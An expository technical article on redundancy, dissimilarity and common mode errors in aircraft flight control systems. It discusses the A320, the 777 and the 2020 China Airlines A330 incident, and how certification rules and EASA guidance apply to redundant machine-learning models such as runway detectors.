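# Independence and dissimilarity of redundant machine-learning components in aircraft systems

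## Why aircraft use redundant channels, and what changes with trained models

Redundancy means giving an aircraft function more equipment than it needs, so that the function continues correctly if one part fails. Each path that can perform the function by itself is a channel. Designers use redundant channels where losing a function, or getting a wrong command from it, could destroy the aircraft. Regulators class that outcome as catastrophic and do not allow any single failure to cause it. In modern airliners, many of these channels are computers. Researchers now propose using machine-learning models in some of them. The behaviour of these models comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Two such models protect the aircraft only to the extent that they do not both fail from the same cause, and engineers encountered this problem of shared failures in ordinary software decades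 ago.

### Random failures and shared mistakes

Hardware fails physically, such as when a solder joint cracks or a memory chip wears out. Such failures usually occur unpredictably and in one unit at a time. Suppose a flight computer has a probability of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, of failing in any given flight hour. If a second computer fails independently of the first, the probability of both failing in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The second computer can be an exact copy of the first, since identical units do not normally have such failures in the same hour.

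Designers do not always claim the full reduction in failure probability that multiplication gives for independent channels. The Boeing 777's flight controls exchange messages over three data buses. Siewiorek and Narasimhan's *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications* lists the maximum failure probabilities allowed per flight hour: 10⁻⁵ for losing one bus, 10⁻⁹ for two and 10⁻¹¹ for all three. If each bus failed independently at 10⁻⁵, the probability of losing all three would be 10⁻¹⁵, ten thousand times lower than the requirement.

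Software has no physical faults, such as a cracked joint, that can affect one copy and not another. Given the same input and the same internal state, a program produces the same output on every healthy computer that runs it. If one copy gets an input wrong, the second does too. The probability of a double failure then equals the probability of a single one, so the second unit gives no protection against these errors. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a review from the UK's defence research laboratory, draws this contrast between identical software and identical mechanical or electronic parts.

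In an invented example, a unit displays height above sea level. Its programmer assumes that no aircraft is ever below sea level, and stores the height in feet as an unsigned 16-bit number, which can hold values from 0 to 65,535. The assumption is an **error**, specifically a development error, because it is present before the aircraft flies. The unsigned number in the finished program is a **fault**, a flaw that does no harm as long as the aircraft stays above sea level. When the aircraft descends to eleven feet below sea level on the approach to a low-lying airport, the value wraps round and the display reads 65,525 feet. This is a **failure**, because the unit no longer does its job. If a second unit runs the same program, it also reads 65,525 feet, and a check that compares the two finds no difference. The programmer's assumption is then a **common mode error**, one error that affects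 several elements which the designers took to be independent.

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in much this way. It carried two inertial reference systems, which track position and attitude, with identical hardware and software. Ashmore and colleagues recount that a numeric overflow made the active unit shut down, as designed, but the backup had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. They also describe a front-line military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed through Mach 1, although the type had been thoroughly tested and dozens were in service. The pilot did not notice, and the problem was discovered only because a weapons test happened to need extensive telemetry.

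Giving each copy its own sensors helps a little. Two air-data probes at different points on the fuselage give slightly different readings, so a fault that only one rare bit pattern can trigger may affect one copy and not the other. But both probes sample the same air, so a fault triggered by a flight condition, such as Mach 1 or an airfield below sea level, will affect both copies at the same time.

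### How the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777 separate their channels

The alternative is to use different channels. Airliner manufacturers have done this since the arrival of digital fly-by-wire, in which electrical signals replace the cables and rods between the pilot's controls and the actuators that move the control surfaces.

The Airbus A320, certified in early 1988, has five computers for pitch and roll control: two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (2001), by Briere, Favre and Traverse, engineers at Airbus's French partner Aerospatiale, states that the crew can fly the aircraft safely on any one of the five. Each computer has two halves with separate processors, memories and power supplies. The control half sends commands to the actuators,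 while the monitor half calculates what those commands should be. If the two results differ by more than a set threshold for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself and the next in line takes over.

This arrangement protects both integrity, which means not giving wrong outputs, and availability, which means giving outputs when the aircraft needs them. The comparison inside each computer protects integrity, and the other four computers protect availability. Airbus used dissimilarity, meaning deliberate difference between items that do the same job, to protect both. The control software differs from the monitor software, so one mistake is less likely to send a control surface hard over. The ELAC software differs from the SEC software, so one mistake is less likely to shut down all five computers. Briere and colleagues count four software packages where, functionally, one would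 have been enough.

The 777 uses voting among three primary flight computers of the same design. Each computer is a channel and contains three "lanes" with different processors. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a chapter by a Boeing engineer, explains that each computer takes the three commands calculated for an actuator and passes on the middle value. If the commands are 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees, the output is 2.1. If a shared error makes two of them 9.0, the output is 9.0. Mid-value selection therefore removes one wrong value of any size, but it fails when two channels are wrong in the same direction.

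Briere and colleagues supply most of the A320 details in the following table, and Ashmore and colleagues most of those for the 777.

| | A320: ELAC against SEC | 777: lane against lane |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Thomson-CSF; SFENA with Aerospatiale | One computer design throughout |
| Processor | 68010; 80186 | Intel 80486; Motorola 68040; AMD 29050 |
| Compiler | Different compilers on the later A330, A340 and A380 | Three different Ada compilers |
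| Software | Different packages, from different functional specifications | Ada in every lane; accounts of its origin conflict |
| Still common | Specification method, air-data and inertial sensors | Requirements, programming language, sensors |

Sources disagree about how much of the difference between the 777's lanes lies in the software. Ashmore and colleagues write that a different team developed the software for each lane. Siewiorek and Narasimhan write that Boeing decided against separate teams, concentrated on getting the requirements right, and ran a single source program through three compilers. Bartley calls the lanes identical, which fits their calculations but not their hardware, since FlightGlobal describes different sets of microprocessors doing identical calculations. In either account of the software, most of the dissimilarity is in the processors and compilers. Boeing had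 reason to doubt the value of separate teams because on an earlier project, the 7J7, the teams had to ask so many questions to clarify the requirements that, according to Ashmore and colleagues, their independence was irreparably compromised.

Similarly, most of the Airbus A320's flight control software specification is a direct copy of the functional specification, which Aerospatiale wrote in its own graphical language. Copying removes translation mistakes but carries over any mistake in the original. On the A340, one tool generates the primary computers' code from such specification sheets. It uses different translators for the control and monitor halves, so their code differs but comes from the same specification.

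Airbus still built each software package as well as possible, and Briere and colleagues call dissimilarity an additional precaution. It has helped at least once. The A320 fleet had flown 1.5 million hours by December 1992. In that time, Ashmore and colleagues report, one aircraft lost both ELACs when its air conditioning failed, because the units came from a batch with a component that could not tolerate the heat. The SECs, which had different hardware, took over.

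### China Airlines flight 202

On 14 June 2020, an Airbus A330 landed at Taipei's Songshan airport in rain with a tailwind. The Aviation Safety Network database records 87 people on board and no injuries. The A330 follows the A320 pattern, with three primary and two secondary flight control computers. Within seconds of touchdown, all three primary computers had stopped working.

AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* reproduces the findings of the final report that Taiwan's accident investigators published in September 2021. The two halves of each primary computer do not run in exact step. At touchdown, the computers switch from the steering law for flight to the one for the ground. On this landing, the time gap between the halves was unusually large, and the pilot was moving the rudder pedals during the switch. The halves of the first computer therefore calculated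 rudder orders that differed by more than the threshold, and the computer disconnected. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, but their halves were also far out of step, and each disconnected in turn.

The loss of the primary computers also disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The spoilers needed at least one working primary computer, the automatic brakes needed two, and the reversers needed an unlock signal from the first or the third. The crew found that the automatic brakes were not working, pressed the brake pedals fully about ten seconds after touchdown, and stopped 30 feet before the end of the runway. The investigators concluded that the aircraft could have overrun the runway even with immediate full braking if it had touched down farther along or the surface had been worse.

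No hardware had broken. The workshop that examined the first computer found no fault in it, and the computer's internal log indicated a problem in the comparison between its halves. That comparison protects integrity, but here it made all three computers unavailable because they were alike and went through the same touchdown. Briere and colleagues had explained years before that the threshold is a compromise. It must be wide enough to prevent unwanted disconnections and tight enough that the aircraft can tolerate any discrepancy below it. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) traces the event to the classic computer science problem of getting separate computers to agree when they may hold conflicting information.

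Airbus found no other triple loss at touchdown in 8.7 million flights and 44.3 million flight hours of A330s and A340s with the electrical rudder. One event in that many hours is a rate of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is a loose estimate from a single case, but it is far above the rate that three independent failures would produce. The aircraft remained controllable in a simpler mode called direct law. In the Airbus design, the direct laws run on a second, dissimilar type of computer, so dissimilarity protected against a failure that redundancy within one type had not prevented. The correction took years to reach part of the fleet. In *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (2025), the European regulator EASA cited a triple loss at touchdown with the same root cause, without naming the flight, and gave operators of listed A330-941 aircraft twelve months to install a new standard of primary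 computer.

### Training a neural network

In all these systems, people wrote down what the software should do, and other people could read the program and check it. A neural network's behavior depends instead on adjustable factors called weights, whose values no engineer chooses by hand. The network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and passes them through a simple fixed function to the next layer. A network that finds runways may contain millions of weights. It takes in the brightness of every pixel in a camera image and outputs, say, the positions of the runway's four corners.

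Training sets them. Developers first collect **training data**, here a large number of images in which people or software have marked the correct corners. They choose the **topology**, which is the number, type and connection of the layers, and they fill the weights with random numbers, the **initialisation**. At this point the output is meaningless. The training program then repeats a short cycle:

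1. It runs a small batch of images through the network.
2. It computes a single number, the loss *L*, that measures how far the outputs lie from the marked answers.
3. It calculates, for every weight *w*, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.
4. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: *w* becomes *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*.

The factor *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Learning rate, batch size and the number of passes through the data are **hyperparameters**, settings that developers choose before training. After many thousands of cycles, the loss levels off. The developers then test the network on images that were not in the training data. For an aircraft, they would normally freeze the weights before installation so that the model does not change in service.

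Training a model again from a different initialisation usually produces different weights. The two models may still make errors on the same images, because both runs adjusted the weights to fit the same labels.

### Where the specification ends and the design begins

In conventional development, engineers write the requirements first and then design the software to meet them, so a reviewer can check which requirement any line of code serves. A runway detector also has written requirements. It must find the runway to a stated accuracy within an operational design domain, which is the range of conditions, such as distance, weather and lighting, in which the model is meant to work. But the training program does not take these requirements as input, and the network learns what a runway looks like only from the images and their labels.

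The data therefore serve both as the material from which the model's weights are derived and as the detailed specification of what the model should do. If the written requirement includes snow but the training set has no snowy runways, the effective specification omits snow. If the people who marked the images consistently placed the runway corners at the edge of the paved overrun area, the network will learn that placement as correct, and a test set marked by the same people will not reveal the error. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, give the data's role as a specification as one reason why existing aerospace standards do not apply directly. They add that a reviewer learns much less from inspecting the inside of a model than from inspecting code.

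When somebody has thought of a gap in the data, it is an ordinary implementation mistake. The written requirements remain the real specification, and testing should catch the gap. Other gaps have no written requirement to test against, because people use machine learning largely for tasks whose rules they cannot write out in full, such as recognising a runway in an image.

Two teams that train separate models on the same data set may not produce independent channels, even if they never communicate. Boeing's 7J7 teams lost their independence through conversations about a shared requirements document, and a training data set is much more detailed than such a document.

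### Proposed functions and the state of approval

Most research on machine learning for aviation concerns functions far removed from the flight controls. Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 articles from 2014 to 2024 and found that 34 per cent concerned predictive maintenance, 23 per cent security and surveillance, 4 per cent air traffic management, and 39 per cent flight management and operation. The last group contains the demanding cases. Many of these use cameras, including runway detection, guidance for automatic landing, and taxiing, where a model might also read the signs beside the runway. In collision avoidance, a compact network could replace a very large table of precomputed manoeuvres. Luettig and colleagues rated the failure effects of only three applications as hazardous, one grade below catastrophic.

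Even modest functions can need dissimilarity. The same authors assessed their own system, which uses a neural network to identify which lights are connected to an aircraft's electronics. A complete loss of this function has no safety effect for cabin lighting, but they rated it hazardous for emergency lighting and concluded that parts of the system would need redundant and dissimilar versions to guard against a common mode error.

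In November 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in entertainment systems. That was two years ago, and regulators may have approved some since. When they wrote this, the European regulator, EASA, was working through a concept paper that set objectives for less autonomous machine-learning applications but gave few details on how to meet them. The US Federal Aviation Administration had chosen to gain experience on individual projects before writing guidance. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was drafting a recommended practice, ARP6983, and had limited its first version to models trained on labelled examples in less critical uses.

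For the most critical functions, the obstacle to using redundant trained models is a lack of evidence about how they fail. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, examined how the established arrangements of channels, monitors and backups would work with a neural network inside them, and found no broadly accepted way to determine how often such a component fails. Engineers justify a second hardware unit by multiplying failure probabilities, which they can't do for a neural network without that figure. They would also need to know how often the second model fails on the same inputs as the first, and as of December 2026 no accepted method shows that two trained models are dissimilar enough.

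## Deciding how much independence a function needs

How dissimilar two channels must be depends on the harm an error common to both could do. Engineers determine the dissimilarity needed before they choose a processor, program or trained model. They start with how a failure of the function can affect the aircraft and finish with requirements on each channel.

The governing rule for large transport aeroplanes is paragraph 25.1309 of the airworthiness codes. The US, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities have equivalent versions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the US circular on how to comply with the rule. Most of the working method comes from two industry standards, ARP4754B on developing aircraft and systems and ARP4761A on assessing their safety.

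### From hazard to independence principle

The first step is a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and consider what would happen if each one stopped working or worked incorrectly. They then grade each failure condition by its effect.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
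| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra workload | Order of 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Order of 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | Order of 10⁻⁹ | A |

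The effects and probabilities come from the FAA. The last column gives the development assurance level that applies when one function alone can cause the condition. The FAA treats the probabilities as guidelines, so a calculated probability below the limit is evidence of compliance but is not always enough to show it.

At the level of the whole aircraft, the severity grade of a failure does not depend on how engineers build the function. If a camera and a neural network replace the radio receiver in an automatic landing system, an undetected error in the runway position just before touchdown is as dangerous as it was with the receiver.

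In 2025, the four authorities in the Certification Management Team agreed on a common approach to shared errors. Their report, *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, illustrates the next steps with an imaginary flap system that has two lanes. The command lane drives the flap motor, which runs only if the monitor lane enables it. One of the system's catastrophic conditions is loss of the flaps without warning to the crew.

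For that to happen, the flaps must fail to move and the warning must fail to appear. Engineers call such a combination a functional failure set and each part a member. In one set from the example, a software error in the command lane stops it from releasing the flap brake, and a software error in the monitor lane stops it from reporting the fault.

The engineers write an independence principle that the command path must be independent of the monitor path, because the safety case holds only if one cause can't produce errors in both. More specific requirements follow from this principle, for example that the two paths must not run the same software.

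An independence principle does not always lead to dissimilar parts. In the same example, both lanes use identical input/output chips, and a design error in the chip could corrupt the flap position that both lanes send to the flight controls. The designers in the example keep the chip and protect the data with an error-detecting code, so that the flight controls reject a corrupted value and use a safe default. The authorities offer this as an illustration of the format, not as a ruling on what they would accept.

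### How errors come under the single-failure rule

Paragraph 25.1309(b)(1) requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and that it not result from a single failure. Designers have to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, so a part whose failure alone could destroy the aircraft is unacceptable even at a failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour. The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree will not happen, but it does not let applicants justify an exception with probabilities.

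This part of the rule mentions failures but not errors, which the FAA defines separately. Errors are still covered because the FAA's definition of a single failure includes several failures unless the applicant can demonstrate that they are independent. If one mistaken requirement makes two flight computers fail together, that counts as a single failure. The FAA therefore expects applicants to assess errors in specification, design, implementation, manufacturing, installation, operation and maintenance that could make several elements fail in the same way.

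The definition requires the applicant to prove independence. If two trained models estimate the runway position and nobody can show whether they tend to be wrong on the same images, their failures count as a single failure, just as if the models were known to share a fault. For a catastrophic condition, the applicant gets no credit for a second model whose independence is merely plausible.

Only the probability limits apply to major and hazardous failure conditions, so a sufficiently rare single failure may cause one. Independence between channels still matters for these conditions, because engineers may rely on it to meet the limits or to justify a lower assurance level.

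### Minimisation and tolerance

The authorities had long agreed that errors matter, but not on what an applicant must do about them. One position was that rigorous development is enough. A team working to level A traces every requirement, reviews every design decision and tests extensively, which should make a dangerous error very unlikely. The other was that no process can guarantee an error-free result, so the design must also survive an error. Each of the four authorities had its own document on the subject, and manufacturers complained that the differences made it slow and inefficient to get an aircraft accepted by a second authority. Specialists from all four met between February 2022 and April 2025 to resolve the differences for large aeroplanes.

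**Error minimisation** is development work that makes errors less likely to remain in the finished design. **Error tolerance** is a property of the design that limits the harm if an error appears in service. The Certification Management Team concluded that applicants need both. Level A development does not make up for a design in which one mistake can disable every channel, and dissimilar channels must still be developed carefully.

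The argument for requiring a system to tolerate errors is that reviews and tests can miss them. Reviews and tests examine the conditions that engineers anticipated, but a dangerous error typically appears in a combination of inputs, aircraft state and crew action that nobody anticipated. The loss of all three primary computers on an A330 at Taipei in 2020 required such a combination.

The main argument against adding a second, dissimilar design is complexity. It means more requirements, more code and more interactions, each of which can introduce errors. The authorities accept this, but point out that a fly-by-wire system is already very complex, so a well-placed monitor or backup adds relatively little complexity. They also expect each remaining error to do less harm in a design that tolerates errors. They give no figures for either effect. Applicants have to assess whether each added mitigation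 could itself introduce errors.

Tolerance also has to cover integrity and availability equally. At Taipei, the comparison inside each primary computer protected integrity at the expense of availability.

### Exposure as low as is practical

The Certification Management Team accepts that complete protection from shared errors at every level may be impractical, especially in fly-by-wire controls, so applicants are not required to achieve it. They must instead minimise exposure by leaving as few places as practical where one development error could lead to a catastrophe.

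The authorities compare this with how they treat an engine burst. Designers separate hydraulic lines and cables so that a fragment of a broken rotor cannot cut them all, but space in the airframe is limited, and moving a line away from one hazard may expose it to another. To gain approval, an applicant must show that the design includes every practical precaution and justify the remaining exposure. Likewise, the applicant identifies each place where a shared error could be catastrophic, adds the mitigations that are feasible and worthwhile, and justifies the exposure that remains. A later section deals with those justifications.

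The authorities call this assessment inherently subjective and dependent on experienced judgement. They exclude numerical probabilities for development errors from the analysis and do not want applicants to express a mitigation's coverage as a percentage. They also set no pass-or-fail criteria, because too much depends on the particular design. Two authorities that follow the same method can therefore disagree about the same aircraft, and the report advises applicants to present their plans early, while changes are still cheap.

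It does offer some guidance on when diversity is useful. Differences must address a specific weakness, and applicants must describe what differs, what stays the same and which errors the difference covers. Using two compilers may protect against a compiler fault, but it doesn't protect against errors in the source code or requirements. Protection at a high level of the design, such as an independent backup function, usually covers more kinds of error than protection at a detailed level.

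An applicant who relies on two neural networks having different numbers of layers would likewise have to name the errors that this difference prevents them from sharing. If the main concern is a labelling mistake in their common training data, the difference does not address it.

### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" has several meanings in aircraft development, and only some of them help when an error reaches service. The industry standards distinguish four.

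**Process independence** separates the people who do the work from the people who check it. If one engineer writes a requirement and another reviews it, the reviewer may catch a mistake that the author would miss. This supports minimisation, but it does not protect the aircraft from a mistake that both engineers miss.

**Item development independence** means that the redundant items, such as two programs or two circuits, were developed differently enough that an error in one is unlikely to occur in the other. It lets the system tolerate implementation errors. For example, the Boeing 777's flight computers use three different processors and compilers.

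**Functional independence** means that the channels do different things. It lets the system tolerate mistakes in the requirements themselves, which item development independence does not cover. Rewriting a requirement as a diagram does not create a second function, because the intended behaviour stays the same. The Certification Management Team recommends a backup function with different and preferably simpler behaviour, fewer sensors and another way of handling their signals. The direct law that kept the A330 controllable at Taipei is an example of a simpler function.

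**Physical independence** separates equipment within the aircraft so that a fire or a burst tyre does not reach every channel. The authorities do not generally associate it with development errors, and a faulty program behaves the same wherever it is installed.

Only item development independence and functional independence provide tolerance of development errors. For trained models, the boundary between the two is hard to draw. Two networks that learned from the same labelled images share a detailed specification, even if their different topologies make them look like independently developed items. By analogy with conventional software, a developer could claim some item development independence for them but no functional independence. A stronger claim would need a channel that solves the problem in another way, such as one that estimates the aircraft's position from satellite navigation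 instead of detecting the runway in an image.

### Assurance levels for independent members

Independence also affects how much work goes into each channel. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent members, ARP4754B allows engineers to develop one or both below level A. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* notes that ARP4754B kept the general principles of level assignment and moved the detailed steps to ARP4761A. The following table lists the options from the previous edition, ARP4754A (2010).

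| Failure condition | Only one member | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A for one member, at least C for the others | B for two members, at least C for any others |
| Hazardous | B | B for one member, at least D for the others | C for two members, at least D for any others |
| Major | C | C for one member, no fixed minimum for the others | D for two members, no fixed minimum for any others |

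In all cases, the additional members must also meet the level required by the worst effect each could cause on its own. If an error in the second channel alone could cause a hazardous condition, that channel needs level B, even if the table allows a lower level.

Engineers who split a level A function into two level B members can't repeat the reduction by splitting each of those into two at level C. However finely they divide the design, every combination that leads to the catastrophe must contain one member at level A or two at level B.

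The standard assigns each function a level that governs the work on its requirements, and a separate level to each item that implements the function. Functional independence can lower the function's level, and item development independence can lower the items' levels. If two separately written programs implement the same requirements for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, the programs may drop to level B, but the requirements stay at level A because a mistake in them would affect both programs.

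Suppose cameras and trained models show the crew how far the aircraft is from the taxiway centreline, and a misleading display counts as major because a wheel could leave the pavement. With one model, the developers work to level C. They then add a second model and make the display go blank whenever the two disagree. If one model is wrong, the crew lose the display, which counts as minor. Leaving aside faults in the comparison, the display can now mislead the crew only if both models are wrong in much the same way. Under option 1, one model stays at level C and the other can go down to level D. Under option 2, both can be at level D.

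The rule allows a single failure to cause a major condition, so it does not require the second model. Using two models lets the developers do less work on each and may reduce misleading displays. But if the models share errors, a function with major effects will have been developed only with the rigour meant for minor ones. Keeping both models at level C avoids relying on the claim that they don't share errors, which is difficult to prove.

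In the authorities' flap example, the catastrophic condition has two members, the loss of the flaps and the loss of the warning. If losing the flaps with a warning is major, since the crew can plan a faster landing on a longer runway, and losing only the warning is minor, Option 1 gives level A to the flap drive and level C to the warning. The warning's own effect would justify only level D, but C is the minimum for a catastrophic combination. Option 2 gives level B to both.

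Both options depend on the independence principle. If the same software drives the flaps and reports their failure, the two members count as one, and that software needs level A. In 2010, the standard sometimes allowed an applicant to rely on level A alone in such a case, if the applicant could show that their checking was independent and thorough enough. Since the 2025 agreement, the applicant also has to look for a practical way to make the design tolerate an error in that software.

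### EASA's check for uncorrelated errors

All these documents assume that people can judge whether two items are independent from how they were developed: who wrote them, from what requirements and with which tools. Training makes this judgment harder, because similar data can lead different networks to the same mistakes. Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, published in 2024, addresses this in one sentence, labelled "anticipated MOC SA-01-9". An anticipated means of compliance (MOC) is a method that EASA expects to accept once formal rules exist. This one covers designs that duplicate a function in independent items to make it more reliable. Under it, applicants should take particular care that the expected improvement is real, for instance "by checking that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors".

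Two models' errors are uncorrelated when each model is equally likely to be wrong on an input whether or not the other is. If two such models each misread one image in 100, both should misread the same image about once in 10,000.

EASA's example uses a different kind of evidence from the 2025 report. The four authorities infer which errors the channels might share from what the channels have in common, whereas in EASA's example engineers examine the errors themselves. They usually couldn't do this for conventional level A software, because a finished program should fail too rarely in testing to yield any statistics. Trained models are wrong often enough for engineers to count how many errors coincide.

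EASA does not specify a statistic, a minimum number of test images or an acceptable margin for the check. It also does not specify whether the errors must be uncorrelated across the whole operational design domain or separately in fog, at night and in low sun. The check is only an example, so an applicant could propose something else.

The word "uncorrelated" is also a problem. Taken literally, it requires a correlation of zero, but two models trained for the same task will usually both be more likely to fail on certain images. Requiring zero correlation would be stricter than the rule for conventional systems, where applicants need only minimise their exposure to shared errors as far as practical. If EASA means "nearly uncorrelated", someone has to decide how much correlation is acceptable, and the paper gives no number.

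There is also some tension over the use of probabilities. The Certification Management Team excludes them from the analysis of development errors, but when a safety assessment needs a figure for how often a machine-learning component fails, EASA wants performance measurements to provide a conservative estimate. When a network misplaces a runway because its training set had no snow, the cause is a development error, yet the event also adds to a measured failure rate. EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more investigation. It also cautions that the available bounds on a model's error on new data are averages. An average over all inputs could hide a condition in which both models nearly always fail.

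The two kinds of evidence can support each other. Engineers can use a measured correlation to find a shared cause they overlooked, and an analysis of shared causes to decide where to look for coincident errors. Neither text describes how to combine the two kinds of evidence.

### Limits on trained models in critical functions

EASA says it will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning part contains no items at level A or B, so the question of how much independence the most critical functions need does not yet arise in practice. It cites limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for several of its more difficult objectives, and intends to revisit the limit later.

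Under this limit, two trained models cannot be the only members of a catastrophic combination, because the options for independent members require one at level A or two at level B. A model can still be a member at level C alongside a conventional channel at level A, provided that the model's own errors have effects no worse than major.

A hazardous combination allows two members at level C, which is within EASA's limit. Hazardous is therefore the most severe class in which two trained models could, on paper, be the only protection against each other's errors. The safety argument would then depend entirely on their independence, because without it the function would need level B, which the limit excludes.

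Whether EASA would accept such a pair depends partly on where the developers draw the boundary of what EASA calls a machine-learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft industry standard, defines a constituent as one or more models with the data processing they need, treated as a single entity for assurance. EASA does not allow any reduction of level for items inside a constituent, but it allows different constituents in one system to have different levels. Two models could therefore qualify for a reduction only if they were in separate constituents. The applicant would still have to show that the models are independent, because moving the boundary does not make them any less alike.

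### The rules and standards in late 2026

EASA describes the *Concept Paper* as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. The paper is not a regulation, but EASA can apply its contents to an individual project through a formal review item. In 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement mentions no new method for showing that models are independent.

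Binding European rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025), with a three-month consultation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, linked to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to individual fields of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 refers to maintaining the current level of safety but does not mention redundant models or correlated errors.

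The industry standard ARP6983 (EUROCAE's ED-324) is late. The first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of June 2027 for a companion report with supporting information.

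Publication may not settle the question of independence. The first issue goes no higher than level C and excludes models that keep learning in service. When SAE International and EUROCAE presented the draft to the FAA in August 2025, they said it would leave the existing system-level standards unchanged and fill the gap in developing the machine-learning part. The presentation does not mention redundancy, dissimilarity or independence between models. Under that division of work, ARP4754B and ARP4761A would still govern independence, and their categories predate trained models. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), issued in June to clarify parts of ARP4754B, describes its contents as recommendations and not regulatory requirements.

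In the United States, the general rule applies to trained models as to any other equipment. Neither the FAA's 2024 circular nor the four authorities' report, which discusses software and electronic hardware, has a section on machine learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such applications with confidence. That report, held in the US transport department's repository, covers work done between 2021 and 2024.

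Under the legal test, failures of two trained models count as a single failure unless the applicant shows that they are independent. EASA has made one suggestion about what to measure, but the applicant must still agree on the method and the acceptable result with the authority for each project.

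## Listing what two trained models have in common

Common mode analysis is the search for single causes that could defeat an independence principle. Engineers can start it before either model exists, because much of what two models share comes from early decisions about requirements, data and tools. The method predates trained models, so engineers have to decide for themselves what counts as a shared part of a neural network.

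### From the failure condition to the shared error

Appendix M of ARP4761A sets out the standard analysis. Analysts turn the standard's general table of possible common causes into a questionnaire for their project and go through it for every independence principle. The analysis is qualitative. Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini (2024) explain in *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace* that practitioners don't assign probabilities to common modes because finding them is impractical.

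The Certification Management Team found that current practice offers limited help with errors in particular. Its report, approved on 8 May 2025 according to Transport Canada's *Certification Management Team Secretariat Task Specific Team (CMTS TST)*, therefore recommends a separate assessment of development errors. Analysts may choose their own systematic method. The one in the report's worked example runs as follows:

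1. Take the catastrophic failure conditions from the hazard assessment, with the independence principles that already exist for them.
2. Draw an error tree, without probabilities, for each condition. The condition stands at the top, and each level below lists the errors that could produce the one above. Under an AND gate all the branches must occur, while under an OR gate any one is enough.
3. Read off the functional failure sets.
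4. For each set, decide whether one mistake could produce all its members.
5. Work upwards from shared resources, such as sensors and data buses, to catch anything the tree missed.
6. Record the independence principle, the weak point, its effect, the source of the error, the protection in the design and the exposure that remains.

Analysts list every weak point at first, even one that the design already protects, and give credit for protection only at the end.

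The flap system in the authorities' example shows why step 4 matters. In one set, the monitor lane fails to enable release of the flap brake, and the lane's check for unresponsive flaps also fails. Both functions run on the same processor, so one design error in the chip could cause both failures. The authorities judge this design unacceptable and return it for rework. Another set combines a requirement error in the flap motor command with one in the crew alerting system. Different suppliers develop those two systems for different functions, and the authorities accept the combination without further protection. Two networks that do the same job have the same function and may also come from the same supplier.

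Lanzani and colleagues automate part of the search by extracting every pair of failures under the same AND gate and ranking each pair by the smallest combination of failures that contains it. If the pair alone can cause the failure condition, a common failure would be a single point of failure, and the designers must mitigate it. If a third failure is also necessary, mitigation is only suggested. Two models whose only safeguard is a comparison between them belong in the first, more urgent class.

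They assume that no common internal failure makes one component give no output while the other gives a wrong value. This working assumption is unsafe for trained models. Suppose two networks were trained on data without snow. In snow, one may report no runway while the other marks a cleared taxiway as the runway. The result is dangerous if the system then relies on the second network, so analysts should keep such mixed pairs of failures on the list.

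### How finely to divide a model

The Certification Management Team warns against trees that are too coarse or too fine. If analysts put all the work of a flight control computer into one box, they may overlook an error that disables both the normal control mode and the function that switches to the backup mode. The control laws, the logic that detects whether the aircraft is on the ground, and the monitors each need a separate box. But if the tree goes down to individual filters, gains and limiters, each piece is so simple that it looks free of errors, even though many of the errors in a complex system, perhaps most, lie in how the pieces interact.

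A workable level of detail for a trained model is each separate decision or product that somebody contributed to it, such as a set of labels, a loss function or a conversion program. A single box marked "neural network" would not show that both networks learned from labels made with one tool. "Training data" is also too coarse, since the images, camera positions and labels in one data set can have different origins. Individual weights are too fine, because nobody can trace a mistake to one of them.
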